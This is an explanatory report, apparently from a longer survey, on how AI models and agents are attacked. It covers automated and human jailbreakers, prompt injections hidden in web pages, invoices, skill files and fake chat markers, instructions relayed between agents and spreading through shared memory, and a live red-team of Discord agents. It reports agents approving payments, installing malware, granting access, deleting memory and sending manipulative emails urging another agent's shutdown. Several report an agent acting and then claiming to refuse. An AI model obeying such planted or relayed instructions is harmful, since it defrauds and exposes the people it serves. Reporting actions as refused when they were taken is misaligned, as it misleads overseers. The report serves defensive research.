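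They also used the formula to forecast that human testers will become less effective as models overtake them. If so, a model's record against people would increasingly understate how vulnerable it is to AI attackers. Models haven't overtaken expert testers yet, since AISI's testers found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 in every round of testing.

### Retrying or learning

An AI attacker can easily make hundreds of attempts, so when it succeeds, it may have learned from earlier attempts or just tried many times. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) provides some of the best evidence on this question. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each attacked all three models, including itself, five times in each of 21 scenarios, for a total of 945 contests. The scenarios resemble office work more than chat. In one, the target assesses vendors and the attacker writes one vendor's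 answer to a questionnaire. The targets had no tools, so an attack succeeded if the target wrote a wrong decision or protected information.

Each contest lasted up to 15 rounds. The attacker could see its earlier attempts, the target's replies and the scoring program's feedback, but the target started afresh each round.

| Target | Contests won by the attacker in round 1 | Within 5 rounds | Within 15 rounds |
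|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 4.1% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 3.8% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 7.3% | 16.8% |

The rise looks like learning, but repetition alone could produce one of about this size. With an independent 1% chance of success per attempt, the formula for repeated attempts gives

1 − (1 − 0.01)¹⁵ ≈ 0.14

or 14%, which is within the range that Jain and colleagues observed. The zeros in the first column don't settle the matter. A failure rate of about 0.6% per attempt would be enough to produce the 15-round result for Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, and a model with that rate would have about a 15% chance of getting through 315 first rounds without a failure. For any one model, a zero in round one followed by a higher score in round 15 is therefore only weak evidence that an attacker learned anything.

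The timing of the successes across all three models is a stronger hint. Attackers won 3 contests in the first round and 32 in the next two. If every round were an independent retry, the first should produce at least as many wins as any later one, because the easiest contests end first. Something evidently improved after the opening message, although an attacker that deliberately opened with a harmless probe would produce the same pattern.

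In a separate experiment, Jain and colleagues tested the effect of memory directly. They ran 36 contests in which the attacker could see what had happened in earlier rounds and 36 in which it couldn't. The attackers with memory won 13 and those without won none, a difference that chance would almost never produce. Repetition can't explain the difference either, because every contest had 15 attempts. Two of the 13 wins were doubtful, since the target had approved code that the attacker had already repaired, but 11 against 0 is still decisive.

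It is less clear how the attackers used their memory. They might have studied the target's replies or merely avoided sending the same message twice. They also received feedback from the scoring program. A real attacker would often lack such feedback, although a supplier's agent would at least see whether the invoice had been paid.

With the attacker's instructions unchanged, attackers won 31 of 54 contests against targets that started afresh each round, but only 17 of 54 against targets that remembered earlier rounds. Almost all of the improvement came from one scenario, in which the target extracts tasks from a meeting transcript. Attackers' wins there fell from 13 of 18 to 1 of 18. In a scenario about a stored password, they fell only from 13 to 11. A purchasing agent that keeps its correspondence with each supplier might notice that a supplier keeps resubmitting the same invoice with new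 explanations. But Crescendo also exploits memory, so keeping the correspondence won't help in every case.

### Which attacker finds which weakness

The overall rates don't show that the targets have opposite weaknesses. In the password scenario, a coding assistant must not reveal a previous user's secret. In another scenario, an assistant decides which conference papers to accept, and the attacker poses as someone with authority and adds false reviewer scores to an author's reply. Jain and colleagues repeated both scenarios with 60 contests per target.

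| Target | Revealed the password | Accepted the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 of 60 | 1 of 60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 of 60 | 26 of 60 |

Opus was the worst of the three at protecting the password, but it never accepted the paper. In one contest, it declined to share the password and then included it in an explanation of how to encode special characters. Gemini protected the password well but often believed the false scores. An average over the 21 scenarios would not clearly show which model is better suited to a company that must both protect its supplier accounts and check claims about deliveries.

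Results also depend on which model is the attacker. When Gemini was the target in the paper scenario, Gemini won 15 of 20 contests as the attacker, Opus won 11, and GPT-5.4 won none. A tester who used only GPT-5.4 would have missed the weakness. GPT-5.4 was the least successful attacker overall, with 17 wins in 315 contests, compared with 53 wins for Opus. GPT-5.4's refusals may partly explain this. Jain and colleagues say that refusals limited what the attackers could find, but they don't report how often each model refused.

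Successful attacks often failed against other models. Jain and colleagues replayed the messages from 62 successful contests, three times against each target. The messages worked in 67.2% of trials against the model they had originally beaten and in 11.8% against the other two models. The direction also mattered. Attacks found against GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, but those found against Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114. A tester can't rely on attacks found against one model to measure how vulnerable another is.

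One fix worked well for some weaknesses but had no effect on another. The researchers added a paragraph to the target's instructions, telling it to trust the main material over later additions that contradicted it. Across six scenarios, attackers' wins fell from 110 of 270 contests to 70. Wins fell from 13 of 45 to none in the paper scenario, and from 10 to none in a scenario where the attacker claimed special authority over a game shop. They stayed at 18 in the password scenario, which makes sense because the added paragraph only tells the target whom to believe, and a target can leak a password without believing anything false. The fix could also backfire if the attacker wrote the main document and the correction came later.

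In the scenario closest to the office chairs, an attacker controls the text of an invoice and tries to get the target to place an enormous restocking order. The attack failed in all 45 contests against the three leading models, which is fairly reassuring, but it worked in 44 of 50 when gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, was both attacker and target. Much also depends on the instructions and software around a model. In an open competition where every team built its defence on gpt-oss-20b, attackers won 5.7% of contests against the best defence and 32.2% against the worst.

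Automated attackers also succeed against agents that can act. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, built simulated versions of services such as Gmail, Slack and PayPal, and an AI attacker that chooses what to write and where to plant it. They refined its attacks against a stand-in agent and then tried them on other agents. Claude Code, the most robust agent, still took the harmful action in about a quarter of cases. When a third party planted the attack, the rate reached 55.7% for agents built with Google's toolkit. These attacks evidently transferred better than those of Jain and colleagues, perhaps because the attacker could use several hiding places in one attack and human reviewers checked the results.

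The agents resisted requests for weapons or sexual content relatively well, but did worse when they had to work out from context that sending a file or granting access was improper. Chen and colleagues suggest that the models' safety training may explain the difference. If so, protection learned in chat carries over to agents under AI attack, but mainly for the kinds of harm that chat training covers.

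### People and AI models against the same targets

The most direct way to test whether human jailbreaks predict AI-written ones is to have humans and AI models attack the same targets. Li, Han and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, using four defended versions of Llama 3 8B. Experienced testers had up to half an hour per attempt. Against three of the defences, their success rate on harmful requests was between 19.6 and 65.4 percentage points higher than that of six automated attacks combined.

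The results for the fourth defence, Cygnet, fit the prediction of ranking less well. Cygnet looked safer than another defence, RR, under automated attacks, but human testers broke Cygnet more often. They succeeded on 70.4% of requests, whereas the paper that introduced Cygnet reported 0% for automated attacks. Those automated results came from a different set-up, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. The automated attacks also had only one message, while more than nine in ten of the testers' successes took several turns. Part of the reversal may therefore come from comparing single messages with conversations.

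In 2025, Nasr and colleagues compared human attackers with an automated search more closely, using 29 combinations of a task, a model and a defence from a human competition to hijack agents. At least one person succeeded in every case, while the search succeeded in 69% of them, with up to 800 queries per case. But the human figure pools the attempts of hundreds of people, each starting afresh, whereas the search had one run per case. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. One automated attacker was thus roughly as good as one skilled person, and the automated attacker is much easier to copy.

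*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, also from 2025, suggests that automated attacks succeed more often than manual ones. Across 214,271 attempts at 30 hacking challenges, the success rate was 69.5% for automated attempts and 47.6% for manual ones. However, participants chose their own methods, and only 5.2% of attacks used automation. Those who automated may have been more skilled, or may have used automation on challenges that suited it.

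AI attackers seem to use mostly the same tactics as people who write chat jailbreaks. *AutoRedTeamer* (2025) describes an automated system that can draw on a library of attacks. Against Llama 3.1 70B, it succeeded in 78% of cases with attacks that an AI model had proposed and in 75% with attacks that people had devised. Nasr and colleagues saw no completely new strategy among their search's attempts, which included encodings, other languages, forged system logs and false claims that a step was required.

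Such a person would still have trouble predicting which model an attack will work on. The answer differed between human and automated attackers for Cygnet, and between one AI attacker and another for Gemini and in the conference paper. A company choosing a model for its purchasing agent would probably learn more from testing a copy against several AI attackers, with invoices like its own, than from any list of jailbreaks that people have found.

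## Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

A model could refuse every forbidden request from its user and still obey the line on the supplier's web page about open invoices, because approving an invoice looks harmless. To resist, the model has to notice that the supplier has no right to give the instruction.

Using tools may also weaken a model's refusals. Researchers have tested this by giving similar harmful requests to a model in chat and to an agent running on the same model. The user makes these requests openly, so text from an outsider can't explain any drop in refusals.

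### The same request in chat and in a browser

Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents*, wrote 100 harmful tasks in two versions, one for chat and one for a browser agent. In one task, the chat user asked for an email persuading someone to reveal their social security number, while the browser agent had to write the email to a named person. GPT-4o complied with 12% of the requests in chat and attempted 74% of them as a browser agent. Agents using two other models from 2024, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1, attempted only 11% and 10%.

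Kumar and colleagues tested two likely causes. They put a Wikipedia page of about 25,000 tokens before the chat requests, which made only Gemini 1.5 more compliant. Giving the models dummy tools, such as one for sending email, made little difference. The researchers suspect developers had done too little safety training on the combination of long web pages, past actions and tools.

*Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?* (2025) changed parts of a GPT-4o agent's software and linked the agent's vulnerability to three features: the software put the user's goal in the system prompt, made the model choose actions step by step, and fed it a running log of events. The first link makes sense because a harmful request in the system prompt gains the same rank as the developer's own instructions. But each version of the agent had only 30 runs (ten requests, three times each), so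 two versions would have to differ by about 25 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

More recent work points to the format in which software describes tools to the model. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Specifications Matter*, found that Llama 3.1 8B refused 58% of harmful requests in chat but only 3% of the same requests when acting as an agent. They then used AUC (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) to measure how well the model's internal state separated harmful requests from harmless ones.

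| Input to Llama 3.1 8B | AUC |
|---|---|
| Chat | 0.927 |
| Chat, padded to the length of the agent's input | 0.916 |
| Agent, tools described in the usual structured format | 0.740 |
| Agent, same format with the words replaced by nonsense | 0.776 |
| Agent, tools described in plain text | 0.885 |

Most of the loss came from the structured format, perhaps because training teaches models to treat it as a cue to act. Length and the meaning of the descriptions hardly mattered. Dummy tools had no such effect in Kumar and colleagues' test, but that test used large commercial models, whose developers may have trained them to refuse when tools are present.

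The gap between chat and agent persists in other open models. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, wrote 384 harmful requests in matching chat and tool versions and counted only those that a model had refused in chat:

gap = (requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe tool call) / (requests refused in chat)

The gap ranged from 10% for Command R 7B to 52% for Qwen3-14B. Command R's low figure is weak evidence of safety, because it called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests and every one of those calls was unsafe. The measure also needs a baseline. Some of the gap would appear even between two chat runs, because a model may refuse a request once and comply with it the next time.

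Adding safety instructions to the system prompt cut the gap from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen3-14B. Gupta and colleagues also restored the internal signal associated with refusal to its level in chat. This prevented 13% to 90% of unsafe calls, depending on the model, mostly because the models stopped calling tools altogether. A weakened refusal signal seems to be only part of the explanation.

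### Refusals that come too late

An agent can refuse a harmful task in words and still carry it out. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, an agent running GPT-5.1 opened a product page, typed a spam review and submitted it, then wrote in its final message that it couldn't help with posting spam.

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, looked for this pattern in six leading models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. They found 219 cases in which a model made a forbidden tool call and then refused in its final reply, even though the system prompt told it to check whether each action was authorised. That is about 5% of the jailbreak attempts under that prompt. Some of these cases are less serious because the model only opened a sensitive record and didn't repeat the personal data in its reply, but a refusal after a payment call would come too late to stop the payment.

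Some agents may lack a good way to refuse. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, a 2026 paper on agent safety, basic agents using GPT-4o and GPT-5 never refused harmful tasks. Both refused more than 90% of them after the researchers added a step for safety reasoning and made refusal one of the actions the agent could choose. The researchers made both changes at once, so it is unclear which mattered more.

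An explicit refusal action won't help if the agent sees nothing to refuse. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) gave Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Opus tasks with harmless user instructions that would lead the agent to something dangerous. Sometimes the agent ran a script without reading it, and sometimes it recognised the harmful content but didn't treat the next step as something to refuse. The models had learned not to write harmful material, but they didn't apply that lesson to actions that helped someone else do harm. Prompt injection exploits the same gap, with the added difficulty that the action may be harmful only because of who asked for it.

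### From web page to tool call

Suppose the office manager asks the purchasing agent to check the supplier's bank details. The model writes a tool call to open the supplier's web page. The software fetches the page and adds its text, including the line about open invoices, to the context under a label for tool output. It then runs the model again on the whole context.

The model should copy the bank details and ignore the line. If it treats the line as an instruction, it may call the approval tool with the chair invoice's number. The software checks that the call has the right form and that the agent is allowed to approve invoices. Both checks pass, and the payment goes ahead.

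To do its job, the agent may have to follow some instructions on a web page, such as one to enter a customer number before downloading a receipt, so it can't solve this by ignoring them all. It has to work out which instructions serve the task the company gave it, and an attacker will try to make the injected instruction look like one of them.

### Two public competitions

In spring 2025, nearly 2,000 people spent a month attacking agents in a contest run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, with support from AISI and several AI developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios. More than 60,000 succeeded, or roughly one in 29. Participants could attack as the user or hide instructions in data, so the total includes both jailbreaks and prompt injections.

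The organisers then replayed a selection of the best attacks on 19 models, including some that hadn't been in the contest. A single attempt got models to break the rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model. With 100 attempts, most models broke the rules in nearly every scenario. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about the contest, Zou warned that an injection that works elsewhere probably affects one's own agent too, but said that recent models were making "incredible progress".

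Gray Swan also ran the later competition that CAISI helped to analyse, which tested only injections hidden in outside material. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of the attempts succeeded. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants successfully attacked Gemini in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, but Opus in only 13.

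Attackers also had to hide what they had done, which is realistic because most users read the final reply and not the log of tool calls. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A marketing email contains instructions to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. An attack succeeded only if the assistant took the intended action and gave a normal-looking reply. In most scenarios, a program checked the action and an AI judge checked the reply.

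The requirement also makes the agents look safer than they were, because an attack failed if the agent took the harmful action but mentioned it. In scenarios with both checks,

P(success) = P(harmful action) × P(hidden | harmful action)

Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those actions also passed the check on the reply, which gives an attack success rate of 8.5%. For Claude Opus 4.5, only 23.7% of harmful actions passed that check, so its 0.5% attack success rate implies that it took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts. Opus was still much safer than Gemini, but Gemini's rate was about 8 times as high for harmful actions, compared with 17 times as high for attack success.

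Other conditions of the contest made attacks easier than usual. Participants saw the agent's whole conversation before writing the injection and knew exactly which tool call they needed. Most of the models also ran without the private reasoning they can do before answering. But participants had only one message to influence the agent and couldn't respond to what it did. Dziemian and colleagues describe the results as an upper bound for attacks of this kind, not an estimate of how often they happen.

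Attacks that beat the strongest models usually worked on weaker ones too. When the researchers replayed 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, 44% to 81% of them worked on each of the other models. None of the replayed attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. Jain and colleagues' AI-written attacks transferred less well overall but showed a similar imbalance between GPT-5.4 and Gemini. Participants could reuse a successful trick against other models, which probably inflated the transfer rates. Even so, a company shouldn't assume that an attack is harmless because it was designed for a different model.

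One template, with only small changes, worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models. It told the agent it was inside a simulation and gave it a fake control panel. Dziemian and colleagues take this as a sign of a common weakness in how developers train models to follow instructions.

As in AISI's comparison, more capable models weren't reliably safer. Across 13 models, the correlation between score on a difficult science exam and attack success rate was −0.31 (*p* = 0.3). The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.74 to 0.29, so greater capability might protect models strongly or not at all. Attacks succeeded nearly twice as often against Gemini 2.5 Pro as against Kimi K2, although the two models had similar exam scores.

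Newer models resist injections much better in some settings. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for browser agents, in which repeated injection attempts succeeded in 49.36% of scenarios against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.29% against Sonnet 4.6. In Saban's own tests, all 140 handwritten injections failed against Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Sonnet 4.6 resisted even when its system prompt told it to follow any instructions on the page.

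The same two models did badly as coding agents when Saban put malicious instructions in skill files, which tell an agent how to do a particular kind of task. The most effective method worked in all 40 attempts against Sonnet 4.6 and in 79 of 100 against GPT-5.4. In the Gray Swan competition, by contrast, coding agents were the hardest to attack. This may be because participants hid their instructions in places such as code comments, which an agent can treat as information, whereas a skill file is meant to give the agent instructions.

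### Faking a conversation

Many chat jailbreaks build up over several turns, but someone who plants text on a web page normally has only one. *ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2026) describes an attack that avoids this limit by imitating the markers that separate the system prompt, the user's messages and the model's replies, so one piece of tool output can look like a whole conversation. In the fake conversation, the user explains why an odd request is reasonable and the assistant agrees to carry it out.

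Chang and colleagues tested the fake markers with a simple command and with a seven-turn conversation, and compared each with the same content in plain text. The figures below are average success rates per injection task for six open models on two standard tests.

| Hidden text | InjecAgent | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| Command in plain text | 15.1% | 5.2% |
| Command with fake markers | 45.9% | 32.1% |
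| Conversation in plain text | 7.7% | 20.0% |
| Conversation with fake markers | 52.3% | 39.0% |

On InjecAgent, the conversation did worse than a blunt command until the researchers added the markers, so persuasive writing alone doesn't explain the high success rate there. On AgentDojo, the conversation helped even in plain text, so how much persuasion helps depends on the task.

On InjecAgent, fake markers raised the success rate of a simple command from 0% to 57.3% for GLM-4.5, but only from 16.5% to 17.7% for Grok-2, whose real markers are less distinct. This difference supports the idea that models learn to treat the markers as signs of authority. A simple filter could remove exact copies of the markers before the model reads a page, but it would miss altered versions, which still worked. The attack also worked on commercial models whose real markers the researchers didn't know.

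### What carries over from chat

Jailbreaks that users send to chatbots often work on agents as well. When Kumar and colleagues added a standard text telling the agent that it was in a sandbox and could ignore moral rules, the share of harmful browser tasks that GPT-4o attempted rose from 74% to 94%. When people rewrote the requests that the o1-preview agent had refused, its share rose from 13% to 63%. Attackers use some of the same tricks in hidden instructions. For example, participants in both Gray Swan competitions faked the model's reasoning so that the model would appear to have already approved the action.

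Harmful requests and prompt injections may also succeed for the same reason, as the format of tool descriptions seems to weaken agents' resistance to both. Pan and colleagues built a safeguard that judges requests using plain-text descriptions of the tools before the agent acts. Across four models, it raised the average refusal rate for harmful requests from 23.8% to 70.6% and cut the success rate of prompt injections from 25.6% to 2.5%.

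But many attacks have no counterpart in chat. Shahriar and colleagues classified published attacks on agents and found that about half were specific to agents, while about two in five came from attacks on ordinary language models, either unchanged or made stronger by the agent's software. These are shares of published methods, so they don't show which attacks are most common in practice.

A jailbreak can also work less often when it appears in a tool's output instead of the user's message. *Retroactive Chain-of-Thought (RetroCoT)* (2026) tested prompts that ask a model to reconstruct a harmful act as if investigating it afterwards. With GPT-4o, the prompts worked on 58% of harmful requests in chat but only 20% when they arrived as a tool result. With GPT-4o-mini, the rate fell from 52% to 26%.

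The 2025 competition found the opposite pattern. Its success rates are shares of user sessions, which can include several attempts.

| What the attacker wanted | Attack sent by the user | Attack hidden in data |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Private information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| A forbidden action | 4.2% | 36.8% |

The comparison is rough, because the two kinds of attack involved different scenarios and participants chose which to attempt. Still, hiding the attack made the largest difference for actions, where the success rate was almost nine times as high, and the smallest for forbidden content. RetroCoT's requests were for forbidden content, which models have learned to refuse, and moving those requests to a low-ranking source gave models a second reason to refuse. When a hidden instruction is to approve an invoice, the source's low rank is the only reason to refuse.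 Good results against chat jailbreaks are therefore more reassuring about requests for malware on a web page than about requests for a payment.

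## Instructions that come from another agent

The purchasing agent can ignore commands on a supplier's web page because the page has no authority over it. Commands from other agents are harder to judge. Suppose the company also has a warehouse agent, which records deliveries and tells the purchasing agent which invoices to pay. The purchasing agent should usually follow these instructions, since that is how the two share the work. The supplier's agent can't give such orders itself, but if it gets the warehouse agent to pass one on, the order will come from an agent that the purchasing agent should usually obey.

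Chat jailbreaks are a good guide to manipulation by other agents only if models respond to another agent's requests much as they respond to a user's. If models are less careful with other agents, a model that has learned to refuse harmful requests from people may still carry them out when they come from another agent.

### One command by three routes

*The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) compared the attack routes on 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model ran an agent that could run commands on a computer, and the goal of each attack was to make the agent install malware.

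In the first test, a user sent the command. In the second, a user asked an innocent question, and the agent looked up the answer in a document where the researchers had hidden the command. The third test also began with a hidden command, but the agent that read the document couldn't run commands, so it had to pass the command to a second agent that could. The researchers wrote six versions of the attack and tried each up to three times on each model in each test. They called a model vulnerable if any attempt worked.

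| Who sent the command | Vulnerable models | Pairs of model and attack version that worked |
|---|---|---|
| User | 17 of 18 (94.4%) | About 74% |
| Document | 15 of 18 (83.3%) | About 58% |
| Peer agent | 18 of 18 (100%) | About 81% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B ran the command when it came from a user but not when it came from the document. Llama 4 refused in both cases. All three ran it when a peer agent asked. Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy, and that safety training mainly covers conversations with people.

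A model counted as vulnerable if it ran the command even once in up to 18 attempts, so the 100% sounds worse than it is. A model that ran the command 15% of the time would have about a 95% chance of counting as vulnerable after 18 independent attempts. The 94.4% and 100% results also differ by only one model.

Fifteen of the 18 models failed on every route, so the headline results can hardly test whether the models most vulnerable to users are also the most vulnerable to peers. The results for each attack version are slightly more informative. Across models, the number of versions that worked when sent by a user correlates at about 0.5 with the number that worked when sent by a peer, which is weak evidence that the rankings partly agree. But at least four of the six versions worked on every model when sent by a peer, so a few different outcomes could change the correlation considerably.

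In the same results, the extra risk from peers came from Llama 4, Claude 4 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the four models that best resisted malicious users. Together, they ran the command in 6 of 24 cases when it came from a user and 18 of 24 when it came from a peer agent. For the other 14 models, the share fell slightly, from 74 of 84 to 70 of 84. Selecting the best scorers on one test makes a decline on the next more likely, but that probably doesn't explain a threefold rise in failures.

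### What changed besides the sender

All three routes used the same command, but the wording around it differed. The user's message and the document both included a demand that the agent run the command at once without asking permission, whereas the second agent received only the command. Models may have refused the user because this demand looked like an attack, and obeyed the peer because the demand was missing.

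The second agent may also have obeyed because of its job. Its system prompt said that other agents would call on it to complete specific operations, so its developer had asked it to obey them. A human sender might have had the same success with an agent in that role. The study may therefore measure obedience to an assigned role as much as trust in AI senders.

A smaller experiment in the same study gives more reason to doubt that trust is the whole explanation. Lupinacci and colleagues gave GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash a tool meant only for testing a network connection. Instructions from the user and in the document still led all three models to misuse it, but instructions from the peer agent failed with all three. The agent that received the peer's message took the network address it needed and ignored the rest. If models simply trusted other agents, the peer's instructions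 should have worked at least as well as the user's. When the researchers switched to a file-search tool that can also run commands, the peer's instructions again worked on all three models.

A cleaner experiment would keep the message, system prompt, task and tools the same and change only the sender's label, for example from "supplier's accountant" to "supplier's AI agent". Chang and colleagues came close to this with fake markers that made text in tool output look as if it came from the user. The markers worked, which is good evidence that a sender's apparent rank matters, but this doesn't show whether models are more likely to follow AI senders than human ones of the same rank.

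Whether an agent follows an instruction can depend as much on where it reads the instruction as on who sent it. Wang (2026), in *Kill-Chain Canaries*, planted instructions in several places an agent might read. DeepSeek's chat model followed none of 24 instructions in its stored memory but all 8 in the output of its tools. The tasks also differed, so the channel may not explain the whole gap. Still, a tester who tried only one of these channels could have wrongly concluded that the model always resists planted instructions or always follows them.

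An agent may also treat the same label differently depending on what else it knows. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes a researcher who changed their Discord display name to match that of an agent's owner. In a channel where the agent had already refused this researcher's requests, it noticed that the account number hadn't changed and refused again. In a new private channel, it accepted the name, deleted its memory files and gave the researcher administrative access. The account number was available in both channels, but the agent checked it only where it already had reason to be suspicious.

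### How an injected instruction spreads

An instruction can spread if it gets each agent to obey it and pass it on. Suppose a delivery note contains hidden instructions for AI systems to treat the supplier's invoices as approved and to inform their colleagues. The warehouse agent reads the note and repeats the instructions in its daily message to the purchasing agent. The purchasing agent's software adds that message to the agent's context under the warehouse agent's name. If the purchasing agent obeys, it pays the supplier's invoice and tells the accounts agent about the new policy. By then, the message may no longer mention the delivery note. Agents can also pass instructions on through shared memory, where every agent that opens the record will read them.

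How far an attack spreads depends on how many messages each agent sends as well as on how easily each agent is fooled. If a compromised agent sends *n* messages, and each succeeds with chance *p*, the average number of other agents it compromises is

*R* = *n* × *p*

Suppose *p* is 0.08. With five messages, *R* is 0.4, and the attack dies out after reaching about 1.7 agents on average, counting the first. With twenty messages, *R* is 1.6 and the attack can spread. After ten rounds, it would be compromising about 110 new agents per round on average (1.6¹⁰). It could still die out early by chance. The probability *q* of that happening is the smallest solution of

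*q* = (1 − *p* + *pq*)ⁿ

which is about 0.34 here, or one outbreak in three. The model is equally easy to fool in both cases, so a test of a single agent can't show whether a network is safe unless the tester also knows how much the agents talk to each other.

This calculation assumes that messages succeed or fail independently, that every copy of the instruction works as well as the original, that each message goes to an agent that isn't yet compromised, and that nobody intervenes. In a company with ten agents, the attack soon runs out of new targets. Independence is especially doubtful where many agents run on the same model, because an attack that works on one will probably work on the others. Suppose one attack in ten works 80% of the time and the rest never work. The average *p* is 0.08, so with five messages the average *R* is 0.4, which would suggest that the network is safe. But the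 attack that works has an *R* of 4 and could spread through the network.

Wang measured how often an instruction gets past the first agent. One agent read a poisoned web page and wrote a summary into shared memory, and a second agent read the summary and acted on it. Each instruction contained a unique code so that Wang could trace it.

| Model | Runs in which the instruction reached the summary |
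|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8 of 8 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 8 of 8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 3 of 20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 20 |

The second agent followed every instruction that reached it, so the differences between models all arose when the first agent wrote its summary. If GPT-5-mini's rate of 15% held for every message, seven messages per agent would be just enough to keep an attack going. The two Claude models passed on no instructions in 40 runs, but Wang's confidence interval includes rates up to 8%, at which twenty messages would be enough. Showing that a busy network is safe would therefore take a much larger test.

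Wang couldn't tell why Claude's summaries left out the injected instructions. Claude may have recognised an attack, or it may just have omitted text that was irrelevant to the page's subject. The instructions were blunt, and a good summary might include one that read like an important part of the page.

### Security and cooperation in a simulated laboratory

*Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) studied how instructions spread among seven agents running a simulated laboratory. Once the agents had started their normal work, the researchers sent one of them a malicious message. The attack succeeded if any agent then ran code that would make the laboratory's robot cause an explosion. The researchers never sent the first message to the project manager, who had authority over the others, or to the robot's engineer, who might have obeyed without involving anyone else.

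Without defences, the attack succeeded in 42 of 180 simulations (23%). The rate ranged from 5 of 36 with GPT-4 Turbo to 18 of 36 with GPT-4o mini. Agents mostly reworded the instruction when they passed it on, so the chance of success probably changed at each step.

Peigné and colleagues then tested two kinds of defence. One added safety instructions to every agent's system prompt. The other, which they call a vaccine, gave each agent a false memory of having received a malicious message and handled it safely. The passive version of each defence encouraged agents to refuse malicious messages, and the active version also encouraged them to try to stop the messages from spreading. In a separate test, the researchers sent agents strange but harmless instructions to see whether the defences had made them less cooperative.

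| Defence | Simulations without an explosion | Harmless instructions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instructions | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instructions | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive false memory | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active false memory | 90.0% | 87.6% |

Safety instructions prevented about half of the explosions but greatly reduced cooperation. In an extreme case, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o withstood all 36 attacks when given active instructions, but it accepted only 16.7% of the harmless requests, compared with 91.7% without them.

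The active false memory was about as secure as the instructions (the gap between 90.0% and 87.8% is four simulations) and did not measurably reduce cooperation. The "tax" in the paper's title therefore seems to come from telling agents to be suspicious, and may not apply to every defence. But accepting odd requests is only a rough measure of how well agents work together, the attackers didn't adapt to the defences, and all the models dated from 2024.

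### Agents on a live server

Shapira and colleagues' study was less controlled but more realistic. In February 2026, they gave six agents email accounts, lasting memory and access to Discord, and twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break them. Four of the agents ran on Kimi K2.5, an open model, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers ignored the agent software's security advice against letting several people use one agent. They also did not try to estimate how often attacks succeed, so their cases are evidence that such attacks can succeed but not for any particular rate.

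In one case, a researcher persuaded an agent called Ash to keep its rules for running the server in an online document that the researcher could edit. The researcher later added a "security test day" on which Ash was to try to get other agents to shut down. Ash refused about half the time, but the researcher kept rewording the instruction until Ash complied and sent six manipulative emails to another agent. When other agents asked about the document, Ash shared the link and explained the rules without being told to. A helpful agent may therefore spread an attacker's instructions even if the attacker never asks it to.

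Other attempts failed. In one, a researcher asked an agent to publish a fake system update with encoded instructions for other agents to send their identifiers to an outside address. The agent decoded the text, recognised the attempt to collect data and refused to post it. A refusal like this protects any agent that would have read the post and obeyed.

Agents can also spread caution. A researcher asked the two Claude agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied, even though they ran on the same model. Doug later warned Mira that the researcher seemed to be probing their systems, and Mira promised to refuse such requests in future. But the researchers found no record of the promise in Mira's memory files, so it may not have lasted.

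An attacker can exploit such warnings too. A researcher posing as Ash's owner told Ash that someone was planning violence, and Ash sent the false alarm to its whole mailing list. Any agent that acts on other agents' warnings has to decide which ones to believe.

### A chain of six agents

In Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026), testers attacked an internal platform where more than 100 agents, each acting for a person, traded goods and exchanged messages. The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and versions of GPT-5. In a test with six of them, the attacker sent one agent instructions presented as a game. The agent was supposed to send back its owner's private wallet data, choose another agent and forward the instructions.

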